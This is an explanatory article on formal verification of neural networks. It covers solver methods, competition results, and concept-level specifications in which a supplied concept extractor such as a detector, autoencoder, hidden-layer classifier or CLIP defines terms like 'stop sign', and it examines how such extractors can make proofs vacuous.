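# Formal verification of neural networks against concept-level properties with a supplied concept extractor

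## What verifying a neural network proves, and why some properties need concepts

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers developed it for computer chips and software, and researchers have extended it to neural networks over the past decade. A verifier takes a trained network and a *specification*, a formal statement of the property to be checked. It tries to return either a proof that the network has the property or a *counterexample*, an input (or set of inputs) on which the property fails. This works for properties that mention only the network's input and output numbers. Many practical requirements also mention concepts. For example, "brake whenever there is a stop sign" refers to a stop sign, which no single input number represents. *Neuro-symbolic verification* is a proposal for handling such requirements by using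 a second trained network to define "stop sign", so the value of the proof depends on what that second network learned.

### Networks as arithmetic

Verifiers handle ReLU networks most easily. These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to the sum z. This function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and it is the only nonlinear part of the network. Training sets the weights, and verification starts once they are fixed.

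Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network small enough to read. It has two inputs and three hidden neurons, and its output is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights to values like 0.33 and 1.13. The new network returns 3.049 on the pair (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). Someone who tested it on those three pairs might reasonably conclude that it also computes the maximum, with a small error.

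A short argument shows that the second network is wrong whenever the correct answer is negative. Its output is a sum of ReLU terms with positive weights, plus 0.07. A ReLU term is never negative, so the output is at least 0.07 on every input. For the pair (−5, −3), the correct answer is −3, so the network is off by more than three. The test results were accurate but gave no information about negative numbers, whereas the argument covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. Verification tools automate such reasoning for networks with thousands or millions of weights. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) likewise distinguish between the statistical checks of machine learning, which try a network on finitely many inputs, and a proof, which also covers unseen data and corner cases.

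### Robustness and fairness as formulas

The property that researchers verify most often is *local robustness*: small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Write f for a network that assigns a class to each input, x₀ for the fixed input, d for a measure of distance and ε for the size of the permitted change. The network is robust at x₀ if, for every input x,

d(x₀, x) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x₀).

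For images, d is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 1/255 lets every pixel move by one step on a 256-level brightness scale. A counterexample is an altered image in the neighbourhood that receives a different class. The correct class does not appear in the formula, so a network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign is still robust there if it does so for every image in the neighbourhood.

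The simplest fairness property concerns a network that takes a list of features about a person, say age, salary and sex, and decides on a loan. If feature i is the sensitive one, the network is fair in this sense when, for all pairs of inputs x and x′,

xᵢ ≠ xᵢ′ and xⱼ = xⱼ′ for every j ≠ i together imply f(x) = f(x′).

A network satisfies this fairness property if changing only the sensitive feature never changes the output. A counterexample is a pair of applicants who differ only in that feature and whom the network treats differently. The property is global because it covers all possible applicants, whereas robustness is local and concerns only the inputs near a given one. Bollig states a version that is restricted to a chosen region of inputs and allows several sensitive features.

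### Exact solving and relaxation

One family of methods solves the problem exactly. A ReLU neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its sum. Once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. An exact tool therefore writes the network and the specification as one logical formula, the *verification condition*, which is true for all inputs exactly when the network meets the specification. It passes the negation of that formula to an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a formula mixing logic and arithmetic has a solution. Any solution gives a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. Mixed-integer programming treats the same problem as optimisation. It uses a variable restricted to 0 or 1 to record whether each neuron is off or on, and searches for the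 worst case. Bollig proves that whether a ReLU network meets its specification is decidable, because the formula belongs to linear real arithmetic, a logic for which a terminating procedure exists.

A check that always terminates can still be slow. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and exact checking is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". Any 3-SAT problem can be encoded as a network in which each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the example clause, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so adding up one such neuron per clause counts the false clauses. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so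 a positive value means the input is not a truth value. A verifier that can decide whether some input makes the clause count and all of these values zero has solved the 3-SAT problem.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest whose organisers run competing tools on hardware of equal cost. The contest includes a benchmark built on this idea: 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, each turned into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100. Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out any method that is fast on every network, but many particular networks can still be verified quickly.

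The other family gives up exactness for speed. The tool passes intervals through the layers instead of single numbers. Suppose both inputs to Bollig's maximum network range from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron also lies between 0 and 1, and the third is zero, so the tool concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, even though the real maximum is 1. It is loose because the intervals don't capture that a large x₂ lowers the first neuron while raising the second.

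The remedy is to split the region and compute the bounds again for each half. When x₂ is at most ½, the first neuron is at most 1 and the second is at most ½. When x₂ is at least ½, the first is at most ½ and the second is at most 1. The sum is at most 1.5 in both halves, which proves the property. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool that won the 2026 competition, describes a larger-scale version of this method. The tool computes a linear lower bound on the quantity of interest instead of using intervals alone, which keeps some of the dependence between neurons. It splits the box of inputs where the bound is inconclusive, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The best tools in the competition all combine bounds with splitting, and the winner falls back on mixed-integer programming only for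 smaller networks.

A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false property, and *complete* if it can prove or disprove every property, given enough time. Exact solving is both sound and complete. Interval bounds alone are sound because they always contain the true range, but incomplete because loose bounds leave some true properties unproved. Splitting on the on/off states of neurons restores completeness for ReLU networks, but in the worst case the verifier must check every pattern of states.

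Actual programs fall somewhat short of the theory behind their algorithms. The mathematics usually assumes exact real numbers, but networks run on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues note that, as a result, whether a point very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of execution. Programs also have bugs. One benchmark in the competition includes planted counterexamples that ordinary search tends to miss. On that benchmark, the organisers penalised eight results from NeuralSAT, a well-established tool, and one from the overall winner, for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample.

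### How large a network

In the main track of the 2026 competition the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, each instance being one network with one property and a time limit. The rate varies a good deal between kinds of network:

| Network | Parameters | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
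| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties let a single pixel vary while others let all 150,528 input values vary, and even a big network is manageable if the region is narrow enough. Transformers are harder to verify for their size because attention uses operations that are harder to handle than a ReLU. The figures for the transformers and residual networks understate what the tools can do on an average image, because those benchmarks exclude the cases that a basic bound method could already prove.

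One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but that result deserves some caution. The benchmark contains hardly any false properties, so it would not expose a tool that claims to prove false ones. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

For every image classifier in the table, the properties to be verified concern the neighbourhood of a single picture. Benchmarks that require a property to hold over an entire bounded input space, such as one on safety certificates for controllers, use networks with two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters. Large language models and similar models are beyond the reach of current tools. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, see "severe scalability and specification challenges"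 in verifying large foundation models directly, and advise concentrating proofs on smaller components. The specification challenges would remain even if tools became a thousand times faster.

### No formula for a stop sign

Suppose the network under verification receives images from a car's front camera and outputs a steering command. The requirement is that if a stop sign is in view, the output must be "decelerate". The required output is easy to formalise, but the condition would have to be a formula over pixel values that holds for exactly the images that contain a stop sign, whatever the sign's position, size, angle and colour. Xie and colleagues consider writing such a formula extremely difficult, if not impossible, and add that anyone who managed it would not need machine learning, because the formula itself would be a stop sign detector. Bollig makes the same observation about dogs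 and cats.

Robustness and fairness avoid this difficulty because neither requires defining a concept such as a stop sign in terms of pixels. Robustness compares the network's answer on an image with its answer on a nearby image. Fairness can refer to the sensitive feature directly because that feature already has its own column in the data. Collecting ten thousand photographs of stop signs and verifying the network around each would not help much, because the proof would cover only a small neighbourhood of each photograph, and the next stop sign the car meets will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Most safety requirements for vehicles have the same problem since, as Zheng and colleagues point out, they concern objects, spatial relations and how a scene develops, rather than pixels.

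The way round that Xie and colleagues propose is to let a trained model supply the missing condition. A *concept* is a property of an input that a person can name, such as "contains a stop sign". A *concept extractor* is a model g that maps a raw input to the values of one or more concepts; Xie and colleagues call it a "specification network" when it appears in a specification. The requirement becomes:

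if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is again a statement about the inputs and outputs of networks, so a verifier can handle it by translating f and g into logic together. Tool support for this is recent. The competition's standard file format could not express properties involving several networks until a new version came out in 2026.

There are three roles. The developer, perhaps a carmaker, trained the network being verified. The *supplier* trained and provides the concept extractor. The *checking party*, such as a regulator or an insurer, runs the verification and relies on its result. One organisation can fill more than one role, but the interesting case is when the roles are separate. The checking party may then have the weights of both networks and still know little about how the supplier's model came to give its answers.

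*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) is an overview of how models that combine networks with logical rules can learn wrong concepts while giving correct answers. It discusses this setting, in which the extractor is "provided by a third party", and warns that incorrect concepts change the meaning of the property being verified. If the extractor mistakes red lights for pedestrians, a proof that the car stops for every "pedestrian" may be about red lights.

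## A neural network as part of the specification

In 2022 Xie and colleagues turned the idea of a learned condition into a working method. They defined a language for properties that involve several networks, showed how to translate each property into a single logical formula, and tested a prototype on small image classifiers. The translation is exact and the theorem behind it is short, but it is harder to say what a proof means when a trained network supplies part of the property's definition.

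### The assertion language NESAL

Their language, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), borrows its layout from Hoare logic, a notation from 1969 for reasoning about programs. A statement in Hoare logic consists of a precondition, a piece of program, and a postcondition that must hold after the program has run if the precondition held before. NESAL replaces the program with a list of network runs:

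{precondition on x₁, …, xₙ}
y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ … ∧ yₙ ← hₙ(xₙ)
{postcondition on x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ}

Each h stands for either the network under verification, f, or a specification network, g. The arrow assigns a network's output to a variable, and ∧ means "and". The property holds if the postcondition is true for all inputs that satisfy the precondition.

The stop-sign requirement looks like this:

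{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The condition "if there is a stop sign" appears in the postcondition because a NESAL precondition can mention only inputs, and whether there is a sign is an output of g. The precondition x₁ = x₂ ensures that both networks receive the same picture. Without it, f would have to brake on every picture if g reported a sign in even one picture.

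A specification can use the same network more than once, which lets NESAL express the older properties. For fairness, f runs once on each of the two applicants. NESAL does not allow quantifiers inside a formula, so every variable is implicitly "for all". It therefore cannot express a requirement such as "for every picture of a stop sign there is a darker version on which the car still brakes", which also needs "there is".

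### From two networks to one formula

The translation goes neuron by neuron and treats f and g in the same way.

1. Give every neuron v a variable Xᵥ for its output. For an input neuron, this is just the input value, such as the brightness of a pixel.
2. For every other neuron, add a variable Yᵥ for the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs (plus the neuron's constant), and express the ReLU as two implications: (Yᵥ ≤ 0 → Xᵥ = 0) ∧ (Yᵥ > 0 → Xᵥ = Yᵥ).
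3. Join the constraints for all neurons of f with "and" to get a formula φ_f. Do the same for g to get φ_g.
4. Write the verification condition: (precondition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g) → postcondition.
5. Negate it, which gives precondition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ not-postcondition, and pass the result to an SMT solver.

Results such as "yes" and "decelerate" become comparisons between output neurons. The network f outputs "decelerate" when the neuron for that action has the largest value of the four, which can be written as three linear inequalities.

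Once the inputs have values, only one assignment satisfies φ_f, the one in which each Xᵥ equals the output of neuron v. Xie and colleagues prove this by induction over the layers. The inputs determine the values of the first hidden layer, which determine the values of the second, and so on. So the formula represents the network exactly, at least in exact arithmetic, and solving it involves no approximation.

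For the stop-sign property, a solution of the negated condition is a picture on which g answers "yes" and f does something other than decelerate. The solver returns a value for every variable, and the values of the input variables make up that picture. The correctness theorem follows directly: f has the property exactly when the negated condition is *unsatisfiable*. (The extended version of the paper has "satisfiable" at this point. This is a misprint, since it would turn every counterexample into a proof, and the paper's background section has the right word.)

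Xie and colleagues built a prototype, the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier (NSV), on top of Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks. Marabou and similar specialised solvers accept the constraint that one variable is the ReLU of another, but not the negation of that constraint. This limitation does not matter here because the fifth step negates only the postcondition, not the network constraints. Marabou could not take queries with more than one network, so the team extended its input language, added a record of which variables belong to which network, and changed how it reports counterexamples. They left the core of the solver essentially unchanged.

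Treating both networks alike can make verification much harder. If f has n neurons and g has m, the solver may have to check up to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ on/off patterns instead of 2ⁿ. A good stop-sign detector could easily be larger than the network that steers the car, and analysing the definition of a stop sign would then take more computation than analysing the steering network.

### The same sentence with two extractors

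The theorem relates f, g and a formula, and makes no claim about real stop signs. A toy example with one neuron per network is enough to show the consequences.

Suppose a "picture" is a single number x between 0 and 1, perhaps the redness of the middle of the image. The extractor reports a stop sign when ReLU(x − 0.6) is above 0. The network under verification brakes when ReLU(2x − 1) is at least 0.3. The requirement in English is "if there is a stop sign, brake". Write G and F for the two neurons' outputs, and s and t for their sums. The negated condition is then the conjunction of these four lines:

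0 ≤ x ≤ 1
s = x − 0.6, (s ≤ 0 → G = 0), (s > 0 → G = s)
t = 2x − 1, (t ≤ 0 → F = 0), (t > 0 → F = t)
G > 0 and F < 0.3

The last line requires G > 0, so the extractor's neuron must be on and x must be above 0.6. Then t is above 0.2, so the other neuron is on too and F = 2x − 1. For F to stay below 0.3, x must be below 0.65. Every number strictly between 0.6 and 0.65 is therefore a solution. Suppose the solver finds x = 0.62. Then G is 0.02, so the extractor reports a sign, but F is 0.24, so the car doesn't brake, which violates the property.

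If we change only the extractor's 0.6 to 0.7, the first neuron requires x > 0.7, while F < 0.3 still requires x < 0.65. No x satisfies both, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver has proved "if there is a stop sign, brake" for the same network that failed before. The network still outputs 0.24 at x = 0.62 and still doesn't brake there, but the extractor no longer counts 0.62 as a stop sign.

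The proof succeeds for every threshold from 0.65 upwards, including a threshold of 1, where the extractor never detects a sign and the proof is vacuous. More generally, if one extractor detects a concept only on inputs where another also does, the first extractor's property is at least as easy to prove as the second's. A proof can therefore succeed because the network behaves correctly or because the extractor detects the concept on too few inputs, and the solver returns the same result in both cases.

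Failures are also ambiguous. If real stop signs start at 0.7, then the original extractor wrongly detected one at 0.62, and the car was right to drive on. A counterexample shows that the outputs of f and g on some input together violate the property. Someone has to look at the input to find out which of the two is wrong.

### The experiments of 2022

Xie and colleagues tested NSV on two standard image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, of which they used the first ten kinds. They checked three properties:

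- **P1:** if a detector g for class c reports that class, then f outputs c. This is the stop-sign property in a simpler form.
- **P2:** if the input resembles the training data and f outputs class c, then f does so with confidence above δ. Here g judges the resemblance.
- **P3:** the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε on every input.

P2 measures confidence as the score of the chosen class minus roughly the average of the other scores, which keeps the formula linear. The paper describes P2 as requiring that f classify realistic inputs "correctly with high confidence", but the formula doesn't include the correct class, so a network that confidently classifies every realistic 3 as an 8 could satisfy it. The paper presents P3 as a comparison of networks with different architectures, but the two networks in each test had the same layer sizes.

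All the networks were tiny, from three hidden layers of ten neurons for P1 on digits to three layers of 35 for the largest in the study. The team shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels to keep the problem tractable, and the digits to 14 × 14 for P2. They ran everything on a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory and a limit of 1,800 seconds per task. P1 had ten variants, one per class. P2 had 200, from ten values of ε (the permitted distance from the training data) and twenty of δ. P3 had ten, one per value of ε. Each variant was run five times on each of two datasets, for a total of 2,200 tasks.

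| Property | Specification network | Tasks | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Detector for one class | 100 | Counterexamples, one timeout | All proved |
| P2 | Judge of realistic inputs | 2,000 | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |
| P3 | Second classifier | 100 | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |

NSV settled every task but one, so the test of the verification method went well. Xie and colleagues said from the start that they were not interested in scale or speed. They attribute the many counterexamples to the fact that they did not train the networks to satisfy the properties.

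The only proofs in the study are the 50 proofs of P1 on traffic signs. In the extended version of the paper, Xie and colleagues attribute these proofs to the low resolution of the images. In the published conference version, they go further and say they believe P1 was "vacuously true", because the specification networks did not detect the class they were meant to detect.

That explanation is very likely right. P1 has no precondition, so it covers every possible 16 × 16 input, including pure noise. If a detector outputs "yes" anywhere in that space, a separately trained classifier will almost certainly disagree with it somewhere, and on MNIST this happened in every P1 task that finished. 50 pairs of networks are extremely unlikely to agree everywhere unless the detectors never output "yes", which may well be the case for detectors this small (three hidden layers of five neurons each).

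Neither version of the paper reports the accuracy of the specification networks. Accuracy might not have revealed the problem anyway, because most images do not show the sign in question, so a detector that always outputs "no" is correct most of the time. It would have been more useful to report the share of real examples of each sign that its detector detected. The study shows that a solver can handle formulas built from two small networks, but it does not contain a clear case of a network that satisfies an informative property about a concept.

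### Keeping to realistic inputs

P2 was an attempt to deal with a different problem. A property that covers all inputs applies mostly to meaningless ones, because almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. A solver will readily return static as a counterexample, even though nobody cares whether a car brakes for it.

To exclude such inputs, Xie and colleagues use an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer (ten neurons in their case, for images of 196 or 256 pixels). An autoencoder trained on digits should reproduce digits well and other things badly. If g is the autoencoder, d a distance, f the network under verification and P the original property, the restricted property is:

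{true} y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) {d(x, y₂) ≤ ε → P(x, y₁)}

An input now counts only if the autoencoder reproduces it to within a distance ε. In the experiments, this distance was the largest change to any single pixel, and ε ranged from 0.05 to 0.14.

To see whether the restriction helped, the team removed it from P2 and checked the resulting property on the MNIST networks with ordinary Marabou. The counterexamples were often random noise, and the team found none that looked close to the original data. With the autoencoder in place, they show two counterexamples that they consider much more meaningful. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to debug a network, but the evidence is thin because they show only two selected pictures and give no measure of how realistic the rest were.

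The autoencoder is itself a concept extractor, for the concept "realistic image". If it accepts noise, the useless counterexamples return, and if it rejects genuine but unusual pictures, the proof omits them without warning. For example, an autoencoder might badly reproduce a stop sign half covered in snow, which one would want the proof to cover. Lowering ε excludes more noise but also more of these unusual pictures. Replacing the autoencoder with a density model, which estimates how probable each input is, changes the measure of realism, but the checking party still depends on a second trained model.

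### Several networks in one query

Other tools shared Marabou's limit of one network at a time. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users of VNN-LIB, the standard query language, worked around this limit by merging the networks into one file before verification. They object that nobody deploys the merged file. Merging also prevents a solver from reusing results about one copy of a network when it analyses another.

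Version 2.0 of the language removes the limit and also allows conditions on hidden layers. The stop-sign property fits this format, but somewhat clumsily. Conditions apply to individual numbers, so x₁ = x₂ has to be written as a separate equation for each input value.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also makes the arithmetic explicit. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which researchers found inputs for which a proof over real numbers fails once rounding is taken into account. Users can still ask for real-number reasoning in VNN-LIB 2.0, but they have to declare the type "real" and thereby accept that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

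A tool may be unable to decide a property even if the property can be written down. The new standard lets a tool declare that it accepts only single-network queries. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and that tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not recognize.

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how hard such properties are to verify. CAISAR lets a user write a property about several networks in a readable language. It then automatically merges the networks into a single larger one, adds any arithmetic from the specification as extra layers, and sends the result to existing verifiers. The team tried two properties of pairs of networks. In one, the output of the first network was the input of the second. Within an hour,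 one verifier reported that the property failed, and two others ran out of time. The other property, much like P3, was that two networks with five inputs each should agree to within 0.125, and every verifier ran out of time on it.

NSV's quick results on P3 are consistent with this, because NSV found counterexamples in every case. A counterexample requires only one bad input, whereas a proof has to rule out all of them.

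Another approach handles a larger network by leaving most of it out of the formula. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a check of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, using concepts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Because ResNet18's final layer is linear, the check reduces to linear constraints over regions of the network's embedding space. An embedding is the list of numbers the network computes just before that layer. The paper reports that requiring a specification to hold on all inputs was too strong in practice. The proof covers a region of embeddings, and linking that region to a set of images is a separate task.

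### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Vehicle, which dates from the same year as NESAL, is the most developed specification language of this kind. Cordeiro and colleagues name Vehicle and CAISAR as the two major attempts at a principled language. They list NESAL as having no implementation, which overlooks the NSV prototype. Vehicle addresses a mismatch that NESAL leaves to the user. People state requirements in metres, kilometres per hour or yes and no, while a network receives rescaled numbers. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs on the two sides of this mismatch.

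Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. A small network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. In the proof assistant Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people, the authors prove that the car stays on the road if the controller has the following property for all readings x (current) and y (previous) between −3.25 and 3.25:

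|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the sensor error, so an engineer can check it easily. The surrounding software rescales the readings from metres before passing them to the network. It applies (x + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto 0 to 1, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. With x₀ and x₁ for the rescaled readings and y₀ for the output, a counterexample is a case where y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. Someone who makes a mistake when deriving these numbers by hand will get a valid proof of the wrong property, and only a careful reader would notice the mistake.

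In Vehicle, the user writes the property in metres and includes the rescaling in the specification. The compiler automatically produces the rescaled queries for Marabou and converts any counterexample back into metres. Daggitt and colleagues divide the argument into three claims. A proof assistant handles the first, that any controller with the property in metres keeps the car on the road. Vehicle's compiler handles the second, that any network that passes the rescaled queries has the property in metres once the rescaling is in place. Marabou handles the third, that this particular network passes the queries.

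Making the conversion part of the network, as CAISAR does, can make properties harder to verify. Alberti and colleagues took ten properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which verifiers normally check with rescaled numbers, and restated them in the original units. The verifier PyRAT settled six of the ten in rescaled form but only two in the original units, and ran out of time on the rest. A Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none.

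Categorical inputs are also difficult to handle. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Treating these values as separate cases slows a solver down, so the variable is usually allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. The solver can then return a value such as 0.97, which means neither "yes" nor "no".

Vehicle can use the same specification for two other purposes. One is to turn a property into a training penalty that grows as the network violates it. This would have been an obvious thing to try on the networks that failed P1 to P3. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies the property, so the network still has to be verified. The penalty is also risky when the property includes a supplied extractor, because training f to agree with g will also teach f the mistakes of g.

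The other use is to export verified properties to proof assistants. Vehicle keeps a fingerprint of each network file, so the exported proof fails if anyone changes the file. That would help guard against a supplier shipping a new version of an extractor without notice. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended the export from Agda to three more proof assistants and used one of them, Rocq, to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time.

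In all these examples, a known formula converts between the two sides. For a stop sign, the conversion would have to go from a road scene through a camera to pixels, and nobody can write a formula for that. Daggitt and colleagues accordingly say that Vehicle is not easily applicable to computer vision or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness.

A user could still write the stop-sign property in Vehicle, since the language allows several networks, and the compiler would produce correct queries about f and g. But the second of the three claims would then need the premise that g outputs "yes" whenever a stop sign is in view. No compiler can supply that premise, so support for it has to come from elsewhere, starting with how the supplier built and trained g.

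## Where the concept extractor comes from

Researchers have defined concepts with a separately trained network, a small classifier attached to the network under verification, or a model that matches images with text. The choice affects how much labelled data the definition needs, how large the formula is and what the supplier has to disclose. It also determines whether the extractor can detect anything the network under verification has missed.

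### A network trained for the purpose

Xie and colleagues assume that the concept extractor is a dedicated network and sketch three ways to get one. The simplest is to train one. They consider it crucial to use a different dataset from the one used to train the network being verified, because two networks trained on the same pictures may overlook the same signs. They also prefer a different architecture and different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training).

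This advice can be hard to follow when the developer and the supplier are separate companies, since both may have started from the same public collection of traffic signs. The checking party would need training records from both companies. The 2022 experiments did not test the advice. Both networks in each test seem to have been trained on the same image collection, and for the digit detectors even the hidden layers had the same sizes. That is fine for trying out a solver, but it doesn't show how much more independent the networks would be if they were trained on different data.

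Public repositories are another possible source. Xie and colleagues suggest that researchers and interested companies could share specification networks the way researchers already share standard datasets, and they published the ones from their own experiments as a start. Those include the traffic-sign detectors that probably never output "yes", and a repository that shared only weights would spread such faulty detectors as easily as good ones. Anyone who proved a property with one of them could easily get another vacuous proof.

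Finally, the paper suggests that regulators might provide reference networks, for instance to guarantee minimum standards in safety-critical applications. Notified bodies, which governments authorise to certify products, might do the same as part of their testing services. The paper names Germany's TÜV as a body that might offer this, not as one that already does. An official extractor would give every carmaker the same definition of a stop sign, and a public body would be answerable for it. But every proof in the industry would then inherit that one network's errors.

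Whoever trains the network needs enough labelled pictures for it to learn the concept from scratch. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object to this requirement, arguing that a network trained to recognise stop signs may already have learned "red" and "octagonal", even though it has no outputs for them.

### A classifier on a hidden layer

The alternative they prefer is to read the concept off the network's own hidden neurons. An extended paper of the same name, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), *Attack logics, not outputs*, uses this technique to search for small image changes that break rules about concepts. The classifier takes three steps to build:

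1. Choose a hidden layer and freeze all the weights of the network.
2. Run the network on a (possibly small) set of images with labels for the concept, and record the vector v of that layer's outputs for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier on these vectors. It computes the score σ(w·v + b), and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b.

Here σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and always increases. The concept counts as present when the score exceeds a threshold θ. Because the sigmoid always increases, that happens exactly when

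w·v + b > ln(θ / (1 − θ)),

and for θ = ½ the right-hand side is zero. This is a linear inequality in v. It cuts the space of hidden vectors in two along a flat boundary, and the concept is everything on one side, a *half-space*. With two hidden neurons, w = (2, −1), b = −3 and θ = ½, the concept is present wherever 2v₁ − v₂ > 3. The vector (3, 1) has the concept and (2, 2) does not. In terms of pixels the same concept usually has a complicated shape, because the layers between the image and v are nonlinear.

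The flat boundary is easy for a solver to handle. The formula for the network being verified already has a variable for every hidden neuron, so the extractor adds only one inequality and no new on/off patterns. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows conditions on hidden layers, so a user can write that inequality into the query without a second model file.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, attached such classifiers to object detectors. They apply the same linear classifier at every position of a layer, which produces a map of where the layer's activations indicate an arm or an eye. One of their rules is that heads and limbs belong to a person, so the detector should report a person near any limb. The method scores the rule on test images, or raises an alarm during operation when the score drops. Despite the paper's title,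 it does not prove anything about all inputs, but they found that a single rule of this kind could uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors.

Their result also indicates that a hidden-layer classifier is only partly independent of the network it is attached to. If the early layers detect an arm but the later layers miss the pedestrian, the classifier reveals the mistake. It can't do so when the early layers miss the arm, because it shares every layer up to the point where it is attached.

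Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) ran into this limit in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, three years before Xie and colleagues published their method. They studied a network from Audi that reads camera images and outputs the car's next waypoint and orientation. Near its output they attached a small network that detects conditions such as "the road bends to the right", and they verified only the layers from there on. This is sound because every image produces some vector at the chosen layer, so if no vector leads to both "bends right" and a bad steering output, no image does either.

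A proof over all vectors would also have to cover vectors that no image produces, so Cheng and colleagues restricted it to the ranges of values that the layer took on the training data, which came from one stretch of the A9 motorway. Ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car has to warn whenever a value leaves these ranges, because the proof does not apply there. Under these conditions they could prove that when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left, but not that it never suggests going straight. They suspect that the network itself is the main reason.

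The attached classifier failed for some conditions. For traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network with a large input and a small output tends to discard, layer by layer, information that does not affect the output. If a steering network ignores pedestrians, a property about pedestrians would be the obvious way for a checking party to find that out. But a classifier near the output may be unable to recognise a pedestrian, so the checking party could not state the property there.

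Attaching the classifier to an earlier layer may help because, as Dankworth and colleagues point out, simple visual concepts may show up mainly in earlier layers and fade in later ones. But the earlier the layer, the more layers the solver has to encode, and the formula can become nearly as large as the one for the whole network.

### A definition in words

Both approaches so far need images labelled for the concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, by Ravi Mangal and six colleagues, replaces the labels with captions. It uses CLIP, which has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions so that the two vectors of each pair point in similar directions.

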